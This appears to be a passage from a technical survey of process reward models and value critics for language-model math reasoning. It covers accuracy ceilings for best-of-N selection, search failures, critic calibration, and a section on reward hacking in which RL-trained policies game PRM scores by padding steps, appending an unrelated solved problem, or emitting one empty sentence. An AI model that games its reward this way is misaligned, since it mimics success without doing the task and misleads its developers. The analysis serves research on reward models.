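Best-of-N selects only once, so errors can't build up from step to step, but it can still reach a limit that no number of samples removes. Agrawal and colleagues derive this limit for a scorer that accepts or rejects each finished solution.

Let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct. Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the scorer accepts, and β the false-negative rate, the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Of all solutions, a share p(1 − β) is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)α is wrong and accepted. With many samples, at least one is almost certain to pass, and best-of-N takes one of the accepted solutions at random. Its accuracy therefore approaches:

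p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

Without false negatives, this becomes:

p / [p + (1 − p)α]

If a single sample is correct 30% of the time (p = 0.3), the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy is 38% at a false-positive rate of α = 0.693 and 48% at α = 0.471. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had these rates on PRMBench before and after Agrawal and colleagues retrained it. With four samples, best-of-N is already at the 38% ceiling.

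Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives set a ceiling on accuracy, while false negatives only slow the approach to it. The claim about false negatives holds only when there are no false positives. Otherwise, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because they remove correct solutions from the accepted pool. Retraining raised the PRM's false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. When these rates are included, retraining raises the ceiling from 0.37 to 0.44, an improvement of 7 points instead of 9.

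The calculation assumes independent samples and the same error rates for all of them. More seriously, the formula requires error rates for whole solutions, while PRMBench gives rates for steps. One way to convert them is to assume that the PRM judges steps independently and accepts a solution only if every step passes, and that all solutions have the same number of steps. The ceiling before retraining then stays at 0.37 if each wrong solution contains exactly one wrong step, and rises to 0.45 if each contains two. These figures illustrate how the limit works but are not predictions of best-of-N accuracy with this PRM.

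Real scores also have many levels, and with a large N only the highest ones matter. Let ρ be the rate at which wrong solutions reach those top scores, divided by the rate at which correct ones do. The ceiling then becomes p / [p + (1 − p)ρ]. If the errors are normal and equally large for right and wrong solutions, ρ shrinks towards zero as the scores rise, so there is no ceiling. But if wrong solutions reach the top scores twice as often as correct ones, perhaps because they can exaggerate some feature that raises the score, the ceiling for p = 0.3 is 0.18, which is worse than the 0.3 expected from choosing at random.

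### Where repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on scaling flaws, tested whether more search keeps improving results. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policies for GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. For each policy, they trained two scorers that started from its weights. The first, an outcome-supervised value model, learned from 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem or 100 per MATH problem. They trained the second, a PRM, on the public Math-Shepherd labels and paired it with its own version of the policy, fine-tuned on the same data.

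Yu and colleagues compared b solutions from beam search with b independent samples from the same policy. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. In the main series, beam search kept b of 8b candidate prefixes at each step, with b rising to 32, so it used far more compute than independent sampling. A second series held b at 8 and increased only the number of candidates, K.

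Search beat independent sampling at first but fell behind as the number of finished solutions grew. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with one solution, but had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook the value model's search at four solutions. At 32, it led that search by about 20 points and PRM-guided search by nearly 30. In the second series, on MATH, extra candidates didn't improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

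The next table breaks down the DeepSeekMath results by MATH difficulty level. Each entry is the coverage of beam search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left one level out of the training data and tested on that level.

| Level of the test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
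|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With one solution, search helped most at the middle difficulty levels. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with Snell and colleagues (2024), who also warned that a stronger search exploits more of the PRM's mistakes. With 32 solutions, the losses tended to grow with difficulty, though the PRM's loss was slightly smaller at level 5 than at level 4.

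Holding out a level widened the value model's deficit by 6.5 points at level 4 and 8.9 at level 5, but changed the PRM's by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The test set has 500 problems spread over five levels, so a difference of one or two points at a single level could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues say that held-out problems make the flaw worse for both scorers, but the evidence is much stronger for the value model.

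They then looked for where failed searches went wrong, using the value model with b = 8 and K = 64. They completed every candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any rollout reached the right answer. A search could fail because the policy generated no valid candidate at some step, or because valid candidates existed and the search kept none of them. The second kind, selection failure, accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures across the two benchmarks, the two policies and the held-out levels. Most of these happened at steps where few candidates were valid.

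Yu and colleagues tried two ways to rely less on the value model. The first replaced the fixed ranking with a random draw in which higher-scoring candidates are more likely to survive. A temperature setting controls how much the score matters, and high temperatures make the draw almost uniform. The second completed each candidate once, scored the finished solution with the same value model, and combined that score with the original. The table shows by how many percentage points each method raised the share of selections that kept a valid path.

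| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Held-out level 4 | Held-out level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Half original score, half rollout score | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Rollout score only | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only 1.1 times as likely to survive as one with a score of 0. A nearly random draw thus kept a valid path more often than the value model's ranking did. Yu and colleagues tested both remedies only on individual selections and didn't report whether they raised final coverage.

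### How much of this is misranking?

Coverage depends on variety as well as quality, so a value model's top picks can have lower coverage than random picks even when the model ranks candidates better than chance. Suppose the eight highest-scoring candidates are near copies of one another, with a 50% chance that all are valid and a 50% chance that none is. Eight random candidates each have only a 10% chance of being valid, but their chances are independent. The top eight include a valid path 50% of the time and the random eight 57% of the time, even though each top-scoring candidate is five times as likely to be valid. Independent samples have the same advantage over the finished solutions of a beam search, which often share their early steps.

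The label "valid" also depends partly on chance. Suppose all 64 candidates on a hard problem have a true value of 0.02, so none is better than another. With 16 rollouts each, about 28% of the candidates will reach the right answer at least once and count as valid. If the search keeps eight, there is a 7.5% chance that none of them has the label, and the analysis will then record a selection failure. Over ten such steps, this will happen at least once in more than half of searches. Since unsolved problems are mostly hard ones, some of the 77% to 89% probably reflects luck in the rollouts instead of errors in the scores.

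Yu and colleagues also studied the first selection on its own, with up to 256 candidates. As the pool grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the rate at which the scorer kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell. Choosing b candidates at random would do equally well at any pool size, and scores with random errors would do better as the pool grew. A fall means that the very top of the ranking got worse, as it would with a feature-related error. Near copies among the top-scoring candidates could also cause a fall, so telling these causes apart would require measuring the share of kept candidates that are valid, as well as whether any are.

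Even exact values can lead a planner to the wrong prefix, so a failed search does not prove that the estimate was bad. Suppose opening A has a value of 0.30 that stays the same until the final line, while opening B has a value of 0.20 because one in five of its next steps guarantees success and the others guarantee failure. A search that keeps one prefix will choose A and succeed 30% of the time. From B, with eight candidates for the next step, it would have found a winning one 83% of the time. The values are correct for a policy that continues without search, but the planner will keep searching. Rohatgi and colleagues likewise show that beam search can fail with a perfect value function.

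Yu and colleagues trained both the policy and the scorer without the held-out level, so either could cause the failed selections on that level. A weaker policy produces fewer valid candidates, and selections fail more often when valid candidates are rare. Training the policy on all five levels and the scorer on four would separate the two causes.

The comparison also looks different for a user who needs one answer and has no answer key, because coverage counts a correct solution from independent sampling even if nobody can identify it. Joo and Klabjan instead measured the accuracy of the final choice, using two small policies and Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Beam search kept a quarter of its 16 or 64 candidates at each step, and best-of-N drew 16 or 64 complete solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems.

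| Policy and benchmark | Best-of-N, 16 | Beam search, 16 | Best-of-N, 64 | Beam search, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

Beam search improved with the larger budget in every row, and its largest deficit against best-of-N was 2.8 points. The crossover in coverage therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to accuracy, at least at these budgets. However, Joo and Klabjan cite a 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues in which PRM-guided tree search did worse than best-of-N, by a margin that grew with depth. Joo and Klabjan also tested a selection rule that penalises keeping similar prefixes. With the same policies and PRM, it changed beam search's accuracy by between −0.2 and +4.4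 points in the eight comparisons above. They designed the rule to counter scoring errors that similar prefixes share, but it would also help if the problem were simply a loss of variety.

None of these experiments identifies the feature that misled the scorer. A first step would be to compare the kept and discarded candidates at the steps where search dropped every valid path, and check whether length, phrasing or layout predicts the score better than it predicts success. Yu and colleagues had already collected rollouts for every candidate at those steps, so the comparison would only have required measuring the text.

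## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A planner chooses among texts the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A feature too rare to matter in a search can therefore end up in most solutions after training. When a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, researchers call it reward hacking. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats hacking during training and at inference as separate problems.

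Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by 0.1 without improving the solution. With best-of-64, the phrase will appear among the samples on about 0.6% of problems. The main training run by Shan and colleagues generated about 205,000 solutions (200 updates with 1,024 each), so the phrase would appear about 20 times even at its original frequency. Training would also make it more common, because each rewarded occurrence raises its probability in later batches.

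Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy π₀. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best policy gives a solution y the probability:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

With β = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The phrase would then appear in 69% of solutions instead of 0.01%. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. Best-of-64, by comparison, can make a solution at most 64 times as likely.

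A PRM that works well for selection can fail as a reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem. Accuracy on MATH was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single sample and 57.4% for a majority vote. When they used the sum of the same PRM's step scores as a reward, training collapsed almost at once. In one of their examples, the policy wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of solution, some of them wrong. The planning scored well and the wrong steps scored badly, so training made planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy learned to plan and then stop.

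This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because selection and training also combined the step scores differently. Cheng and colleagues gave most of the weight to the lowest scores for selection but used a plain sum for training, and they blame the sum for the collapse. The problem also occurs with other reward models. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported that policies trained on popular reward models produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps.

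### Two ways to score well and solve nothing

Tiwari and colleagues, who had found that style edits barely changed two PRMs' scores, also trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with PRM scores as the only reward. They used problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition for secondary-school students. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, and the other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

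| PRM used as reward | Reward during training | Accuracy on the training problems | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% | One sentence with no mathematics |

According to the paper's abstract, rewards were above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but in the detailed results only the Qwen run exceeds 0.9. The AIME set has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one correct answer.

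To find out what had raised Skywork's scores, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded versions scored 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, and they attribute that 43% to style.

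That figure applies only to Skywork, and it lacks a control, because the paper gives no score for reworded solutions from the untrained policy. The earlier edits lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by an average of 0.02. If rewording lowered the untrained policy's scores by the same amount, the share of the gain due to style would drop from 43% to 38%. The paper calls the other 57% the content component, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning, because a solution's length, layout and number of steps can survive rewording. Since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, shortcuts could account for much more than 43% of the gain.

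Rewording lowered the scores of the trained policy's solutions about eight times as much as it had lowered those of ordinary solutions. This would be expected if the policy had learned to use wording that ordinary solutions seldom contain. But the earlier test on ordinary solutions used the larger PRM, which had also been harder to manipulate with optimised tokens, so the size of the PRM may explain some of the difference.

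The policy trained on Qwen's PRM ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest step score, and this sentence makes no claim that could be wrong, so adding a real calculation could lower the reward but not raise it. The failure comes from rewarding the absence of errors without requiring an answer. It doesn't require a spurious feature, since the PRM was arguably right to score the sentence highly.

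Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, saw something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process scores alone. Its responses got shorter and eventually became short, meaningless strings. They hypothesize that when the early steps of a solution score below average, training makes the whole opening less likely, and a good later step can't make up for it. They argue that even perfect process scores would be unsafe for this reason. This explanation seems less necessary for the run by Tiwari and colleagues, where the empty sentence earned the highest possible reward.

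### Were the problems too hard?

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve very few AIME problems, which limits what we can conclude from the low accuracy. Suppose 1% of its attempts succeed and GRPO samples 16 solutions per problem. At most 15% of the groups will contain a correct solution. In the rest, the algorithm can only reinforce some wrong solutions over others. A good PRM might still reward partial progress, but it can't reward a correct answer that the policy never writes. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), makes the general point that the starting policy limits what training can explore.

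The experiments lack a control run on the same problems with the same policy, rewarded for correct final answers. If accuracy stayed near 3% there too, the flat accuracy in the PRM runs would be little evidence about the PRMs. Regardless of that result, Skywork's PRM overestimated the chance of success, with an average estimate above 0.8 for solutions of which at most about 4% were correct.

Other experiments show that a policy can collapse without such hard problems. Ding, Lv and colleagues trained their models on MATH, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 55% of the test problems when given four worked examples. They also used the same Qwen PRM, so the collapse into near-empty text doesn't depend on AIME. The elaborate reasoning that Skywork rewarded might depend on it, because on problems that the policy can often solve, correct solutions would compete with the elaborate wrong ones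 and might score higher. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test this.

### One PRM, opposite exploits

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, started from a stronger policy, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they had fine-tuned to 79.0% accuracy on MATH-500. They trained it further with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. Their 14-billion-parameter PRM writes a judgment on each step and then a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They tried several formulas for turning these judgments into rewards, and the weakness that the policy exploited depended on the formula.

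| Reward design | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Final verdict only, with no rules on format | To append a different, solved problem |
| 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × verdict | To split the work into more steps |
| Selective advantage, with no penalty on steps | To split the work into more steps |
| Global step reward, with no penalty on steps | To put the whole solution in one step |

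When the reward came from the verdict alone, it reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk would take, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which was not part of the problem. The matrix calculation was correct, and the PRM gave the response a reward of 1. With a version that wrote only the verdict, without judging the steps, the collapse came later, at about update 400.

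The second formula rewards the share of steps that are correct, so adding trivial steps reduces the effect of mistakes. Rahman and colleagues show the policy solving one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, so the example shows padding but no loss of accuracy. GRPO can turn a small gain from padding into a large advantage, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only 0.011. But if 15 of 16 solutions have identical rewards and the other has a reward that is higher by any amount, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. When the verdicts in a group all agree, the whole training signal can come from padding.

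To avoid rewarding wrong steps in accepted solutions or penalising correct steps in rejected ones, selective advantage sets the training signal for those steps to zero. Rahman and colleagues found that the PRM marked few steps as wrong in very long solutions, so the filter stopped working. The formula suggests why training would favour long solutions. It reinforces every step marked correct in an accepted solution and exempts every step marked correct in a rejected one from the penalty. A long solution whose mistakes the PRM misses can therefore be reinforced if it is accepted, but receives little penalty if it is rejected.

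The global step reward gives each correct step 1/K in a solution of K steps, and each wrong step −1/K. If every step is correct, these rewards add up to 1 whatever K is. But the method subtracts the average step reward μ from each step before adding them up, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. The signal for the first step is therefore:

(1 − K × μ) / σ

If μ is 0.1, a ten-step solution gets zero and a one-step solution gets 0.9/σ, though both are entirely correct. When μ is positive, using fewer steps raises the policy's score, so the policy put whole solutions inside a single pair of step markers.

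The same PRM led to longer solutions under one formula and to single steps under another. A bias toward length in the PRM can't explain both, so a shortcut can come from how a developer combines the scores rather than from the scores themselves. The appended problems are closer to a true failure of the PRM, because it gave credit for correct mathematics that had nothing to do with the question.

PRM rewards can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues required each response to give exactly one answer, with nothing after it, and then trained a policy on the verdict of a PRM that explains its judgments. The policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for matching the correct answers. The gap was about the same when averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem (45.2% to 41.4%), so it doesn't depend on a single lucky answer, though it could still depend on the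 particular training runs.

### Subtracting the score instead of rewarding it

Shan and colleagues argue that a critic used as a baseline is resistant to reward hacking, even if its estimates are poor. A baseline is a number that the training algorithm subtracts from the actual reward. Write R for the final reward, 1 or 0, and v for the critic's estimate. Their setting gives each step the signal:

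R − v(prefix)

The prefix here ends just before the step. If the critic's estimate of the chance of success at that point is 70%, the step gets +0.3 when the solution succeeds and −0.7 when it fails.

The baseline has no effect on the average update because it is the same for every step the policy might have chosen. The algorithm multiplies the signal by ∇ log π(step | prefix), the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make that step more likely. Averaged over the possible steps, the baseline's contribution is:

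Σ π(step | prefix) × ∇ log π(step | prefix) × v(prefix) = v(prefix) × ∇ Σ π(step | prefix) = v(prefix) × ∇1 = 0

A bad estimate makes individual updates noisier, but it doesn't push the policy towards the features that the critic overrates, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose step A leads to success 50% of the time and step B 60% of the time, but A contains a phrase that inflates the critic's score, so the critic gives 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B. If those scores are the reward, training favours A by 0.2. If the reward is the final outcome and the critic only supplies the baseline, the average signals are 0.5 − v for A and 0.6 − v for B, where v is the critic's score for the prefix before the step. B then leads by 0.1 for any value of v.

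This protection depends on a setting called λ in generalized advantage estimation, the usual way of computing the signal in PPO. Shan and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives the formula above. With a lower λ, the critic's estimate for the prefix after the step partly replaces the actual outcome. If one more step finishes the solution, the signal is:

λ × R + (1 − λ) × v(prefix + step) − v(prefix)

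In the example, A's average lead over B is then 0.2 − 0.3λ, so training favours A, the worse step, whenever λ is below two thirds. At λ = 0, that lead includes the critic's full error.

Even at λ = 1, the result isn't exact in practice. PPO limits how far one update can change a step's probability, and whether the limit applies depends partly on the sign of the signal, which a bad baseline can flip. The argument also covers only the critic's errors. If the answer checker is wrong, training directly rewards the checker's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found that long, repetitive solutions the checker had marked correct could make training collapse within five updates.

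A planner has no such protection, because it chooses without access to R. It ranks candidates by v(prefix + step), the term that disappears from the training signal at λ = 1. Subtracting the shared v(prefix) wouldn't change that ranking. In the example, the planner picks A every time and loses 10 percentage points because the critic gives higher values to steps with the phrase.

The results from Shan and colleagues fit this difference, though they didn't test the same critic's scores as a reward. Their conventional critic would be a poor guide for search, because it picked the best of eight candidates only 20% of the time, against 12.5% for a random choice. A newer critic that reasons before scoring managed 33%. But a conventional critic did no visible harm as the baseline in training, where three runs averaged 50.9% on six benchmarks, slightly above the 50.0% from three GRPO runs with no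 critic.

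## Tests on new problems and with new policies

A value model learns from one set of problems and usually one policy, but developers often want to use it on other problems or with another policy. Its estimates can get worse in either case, for different reasons.

New problems can change how a feature relates to success. In the earlier example, half of the problems were easy, and the model learned to predict a success rate of 76% for prefixes with F and 34% for prefixes without it. Suppose the model then scores a set in which 90% of the problems are hard. The same policy succeeds 42% of the time from prefixes with F and 22% of the time from prefixes without it. The value of each prefix is the same as before, but F has become a weaker sign of an easy problem.

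A new policy changes the true value of a prefix. Suppose prefix A still needs one difficult integral and prefix B needs a page of routine algebra. A strong policy finishes A correctly 90% of the time and B 70% of the time, while a weak policy does so 30% and 60% of the time. A model that had learned the strong policy's values exactly would overestimate both prefixes for the weak policy and rank them in the wrong order, without having learned any spurious feature. A new policy also writes differently, which can change what the features of a prefix indicate about its value.

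Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly. Write V₁ for the prefix value under the policy that produced the training labels and V₂ for the value under the policy that the planner guides:

score − V₂ = (score − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂)

A spurious feature can affect only the first bracketed term. The second term is a real difference between two policies, so better training on the first policy's rollouts can't remove it.

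Qiao and colleagues examined both parts with a PRM for reasoning about images, trained on rollouts from InternVL2.5 models. Their weaker policy was the 2-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model.

| Problems | Labelling policy | Weaker policy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | MathV360K: errors centred near zero | UniGeo: scores too high |
| New | Geometry3K: much larger errors | MathVision: scores further too high |

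The pattern fits the formula, but each cell uses a different dataset, so the problems change along with the policy. Running both policies from the same UniGeo prefixes would have measured the second bracket directly.

A weaker policy may not explain all the overestimation. The team also tested a standard PRM with InternVL3-8B, which is newer than the models that supplied the labels. Scores that were too high accounted for 93% of the squared error, averaged over four benchmarks. Unless InternVL3-8B is worse at these problems than the labelling models, most of that overestimation must come from the first bracket.

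### Overconfidence with weaker policies

The most detailed figures on this come from Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*. They took solutions from six policies, ran eight rollouts from every prefix, and compared the success rates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped prefixes with similar scores, took the gap between the average score and the average success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The table shows this error beside each policy's single-sample accuracy. The two R1 models learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

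| Policy | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AIME accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 0.16 | 9.3 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 0.10 | 8.9 | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 0.11 | 14.1 | 0.51 |

Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate success more for weaker policies and harder problems. On MATH500, the error grows as the policies get weaker, but on AIME the order is nearly reversed, with the largest error for the most accurate policy and the smallest for the least accurate.

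Almost all of the AIME error is overestimation, so adding the error to a policy's accuracy roughly gives its average score. That score is about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B, a gap of 0.4 between policies whose accuracy differs by only 0.14. The PRM may be responding to a style of writing that usually accompanies success, but two other explanations are plausible. Its designers built it to find the first wrong step, so a solution that is sound so far should get a high score even if the policy will probably never finish it. The R1 models also write long solutions, and a limit on rollout length would lower their measured success rate, as it did in Bulut's experiment.

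A uniform overestimate doesn't change how a planner ranks candidates, but it matters when a system uses the score as a probability, for example to decide how many solutions to sample. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is:

N = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.226, the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, N is about 18. Park and colleagues applied the formula to the PRM's score for the question alone, with a maximum of 64 samples. With the uncorrected PRM, the average was about one sample per problem, so almost every question must have scored at least 0.99. This reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B to 22.8%, compared with 47.6% with all 64 samples. The average number of samples was the same for all six policies, because the PRM's input did not include which policy would answer.

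Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the PRM to predict success rates, using rollouts on 500 problems from the MATH training set. The calibration error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07. For Llama-3.2-1B it fell to 0.004, but a model that predicted zero for every prefix would do about as well, because this policy almost never succeeds on AIME. Park and colleagues warn that a predictor that gives the same answer every time can score well on this measure.

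Methods that apply one fixed adjustment to all scores often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B but typically failed on AIME. The same score apparently corresponds to different chances of success on different problems, as one would expect if new problems had changed what the features indicate. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) instead let the adjustment depend on the PRM's internal activations. They report substantially better calibration on MATH-500 and AIME for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably.

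### What GPT-5 didn't know

Even a much stronger model can estimate another model's chance of success poorly. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 unfinished solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and asked for the chance of success. They did the same with their own critics, which write an analysis before giving a score from 0 to 10. In one version of the prompt, they stated the policy's size and average success rate and asked the critic to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates.

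| Critic | With policy information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5's analyses | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After further training on actual outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 can check whether the steps are right, but the prefix value also depends on how often an 8-billion-parameter model will make mistakes in the remaining steps. GPT-5 can't determine that from the question, and a short prefix gives few clues. In the prompt that Shan and colleagues print, the policy's average success rate is 0.29, so the policy may be likely to fail on a solution that GPT-5 could easily finish. However, the paper gives only squared errors, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was too optimistic.

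Adding information about the policy to the prompt lowered GPT-5's error by 21%. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on outcomes had less than half the error of GPT-5 with that information, even though the critic's own prompt included none. An average success rate is the same for every prefix, so it can correct estimates that are too high or too low overall, but it doesn't show which kinds of steps this policy fails at, which a critic can learn from outcomes.

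It's less clear why the information still helped after training. The policy was fixed, so the critic could have learned its size and average success rate from the outcomes. The instruction to look for signs of the policy's ability may have been more useful than the numbers.

### Scoring in one pass

Shan and colleagues have a more basic explanation for poor value estimates. A conventional critic computes its score in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and they argue that this may be too little computation however large the layers are. The argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them:

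1. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute only a limited class of functions in one pass if its depth and numerical precision are limited. This class, TC⁰, contains what circuits of fixed depth can compute.
2. Guhao Feng and Han Zhong constructed a family of decision problems in which computing the value function is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the input's length.
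3. Most theorists believe that some polynomial-time problems lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no one-pass critic can represent all of these value functions exactly.
4. A Transformer that writes intermediate steps can solve any polynomial-time problem, given enough steps.

The argument shows that such value functions exist, but not that the values of ordinary mathematical prefixes are among them. It is also about exact values, but a planner needs only a good approximation. In practice, the reasoning critic writes about 300 tokens, while the policy's solutions can be as long as 8,192 tokens, so the critic can't work through the rest of each solution.

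According to the theory, enlarging a one-pass critic should help little. To test this, Shan and colleagues froze the policy and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to estimate its values. They tuned the training settings for each size of one-pass critic and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The test used 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 rollouts from each prefix.

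The one-pass critics had similar errors at every size, but these varied sharply from seed to seed. The reasoning critics had lower errors at every size, improved as they grew, and varied much less between seeds. They first learned to imitate GPT-5's analyses, but this stage was not essential. An 8-billion-parameter critic reached an error of 0.056 without it and 0.051 with it.

These results fit the theory, but the two critics differ in more than the amount of computation they use. A one-pass critic replaces the language model's output layer with a new one that produces a number, whereas the reasoning critic keeps the original layer and gives its estimate in words. The prompt also tells the reasoning critic what to look for. Testing a critic that keeps the original output layer and the prompt but must give its score immediately would show how much the reasoning contributes.

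If one-pass critics can't do enough computation to work out a prefix's value, that would also help explain why they rely on spurious features instead.

The ranking test is closer to what a planner needs. Shan and colleagues sampled eight candidate segments for each of 1,024 problems, estimated each candidate's value with 32 rollouts, and checked how often each critic gave its highest score to the one with the highest rollout estimate.

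| Candidates | Random choice (%) | One-pass critic (%) | Reasoning critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The reasoning critic's lead can't come from judging problem difficulty better, because the candidates all answer the same problem. The lead is fairly steady at 10.7, 10.4 and 12.8 points, although Shan and colleagues say it widens with more candidates. Both critics are probably somewhat better than the table suggests, because the candidate labelled best will sometimes not be the best. With 32 rollouts, the standard error of an estimated value can be as high as 9 points.

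Reinforcement learning with the reasoning critic also produced a better policy. Average accuracy was 51.9% in one run, compared with 50.9% over three runs with a one-pass critic, but each round of training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation. Shan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning critic is better at evaluating a policy as it moves away from its starting point. However, both critics kept learning from the changing policy, so the experiment doesn't show how either would score a policy it hadn't been trained on.

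### Increasingly distant problems

Shan and colleagues tested the critics on new problems by training them on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and measuring their errors on three other datasets. They rated the shift from the training data as mild for MATH500, moderate for AIME 2024, and high for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Dataset | One-pass critic's error | Reasoning critic's error | Reduction |
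|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

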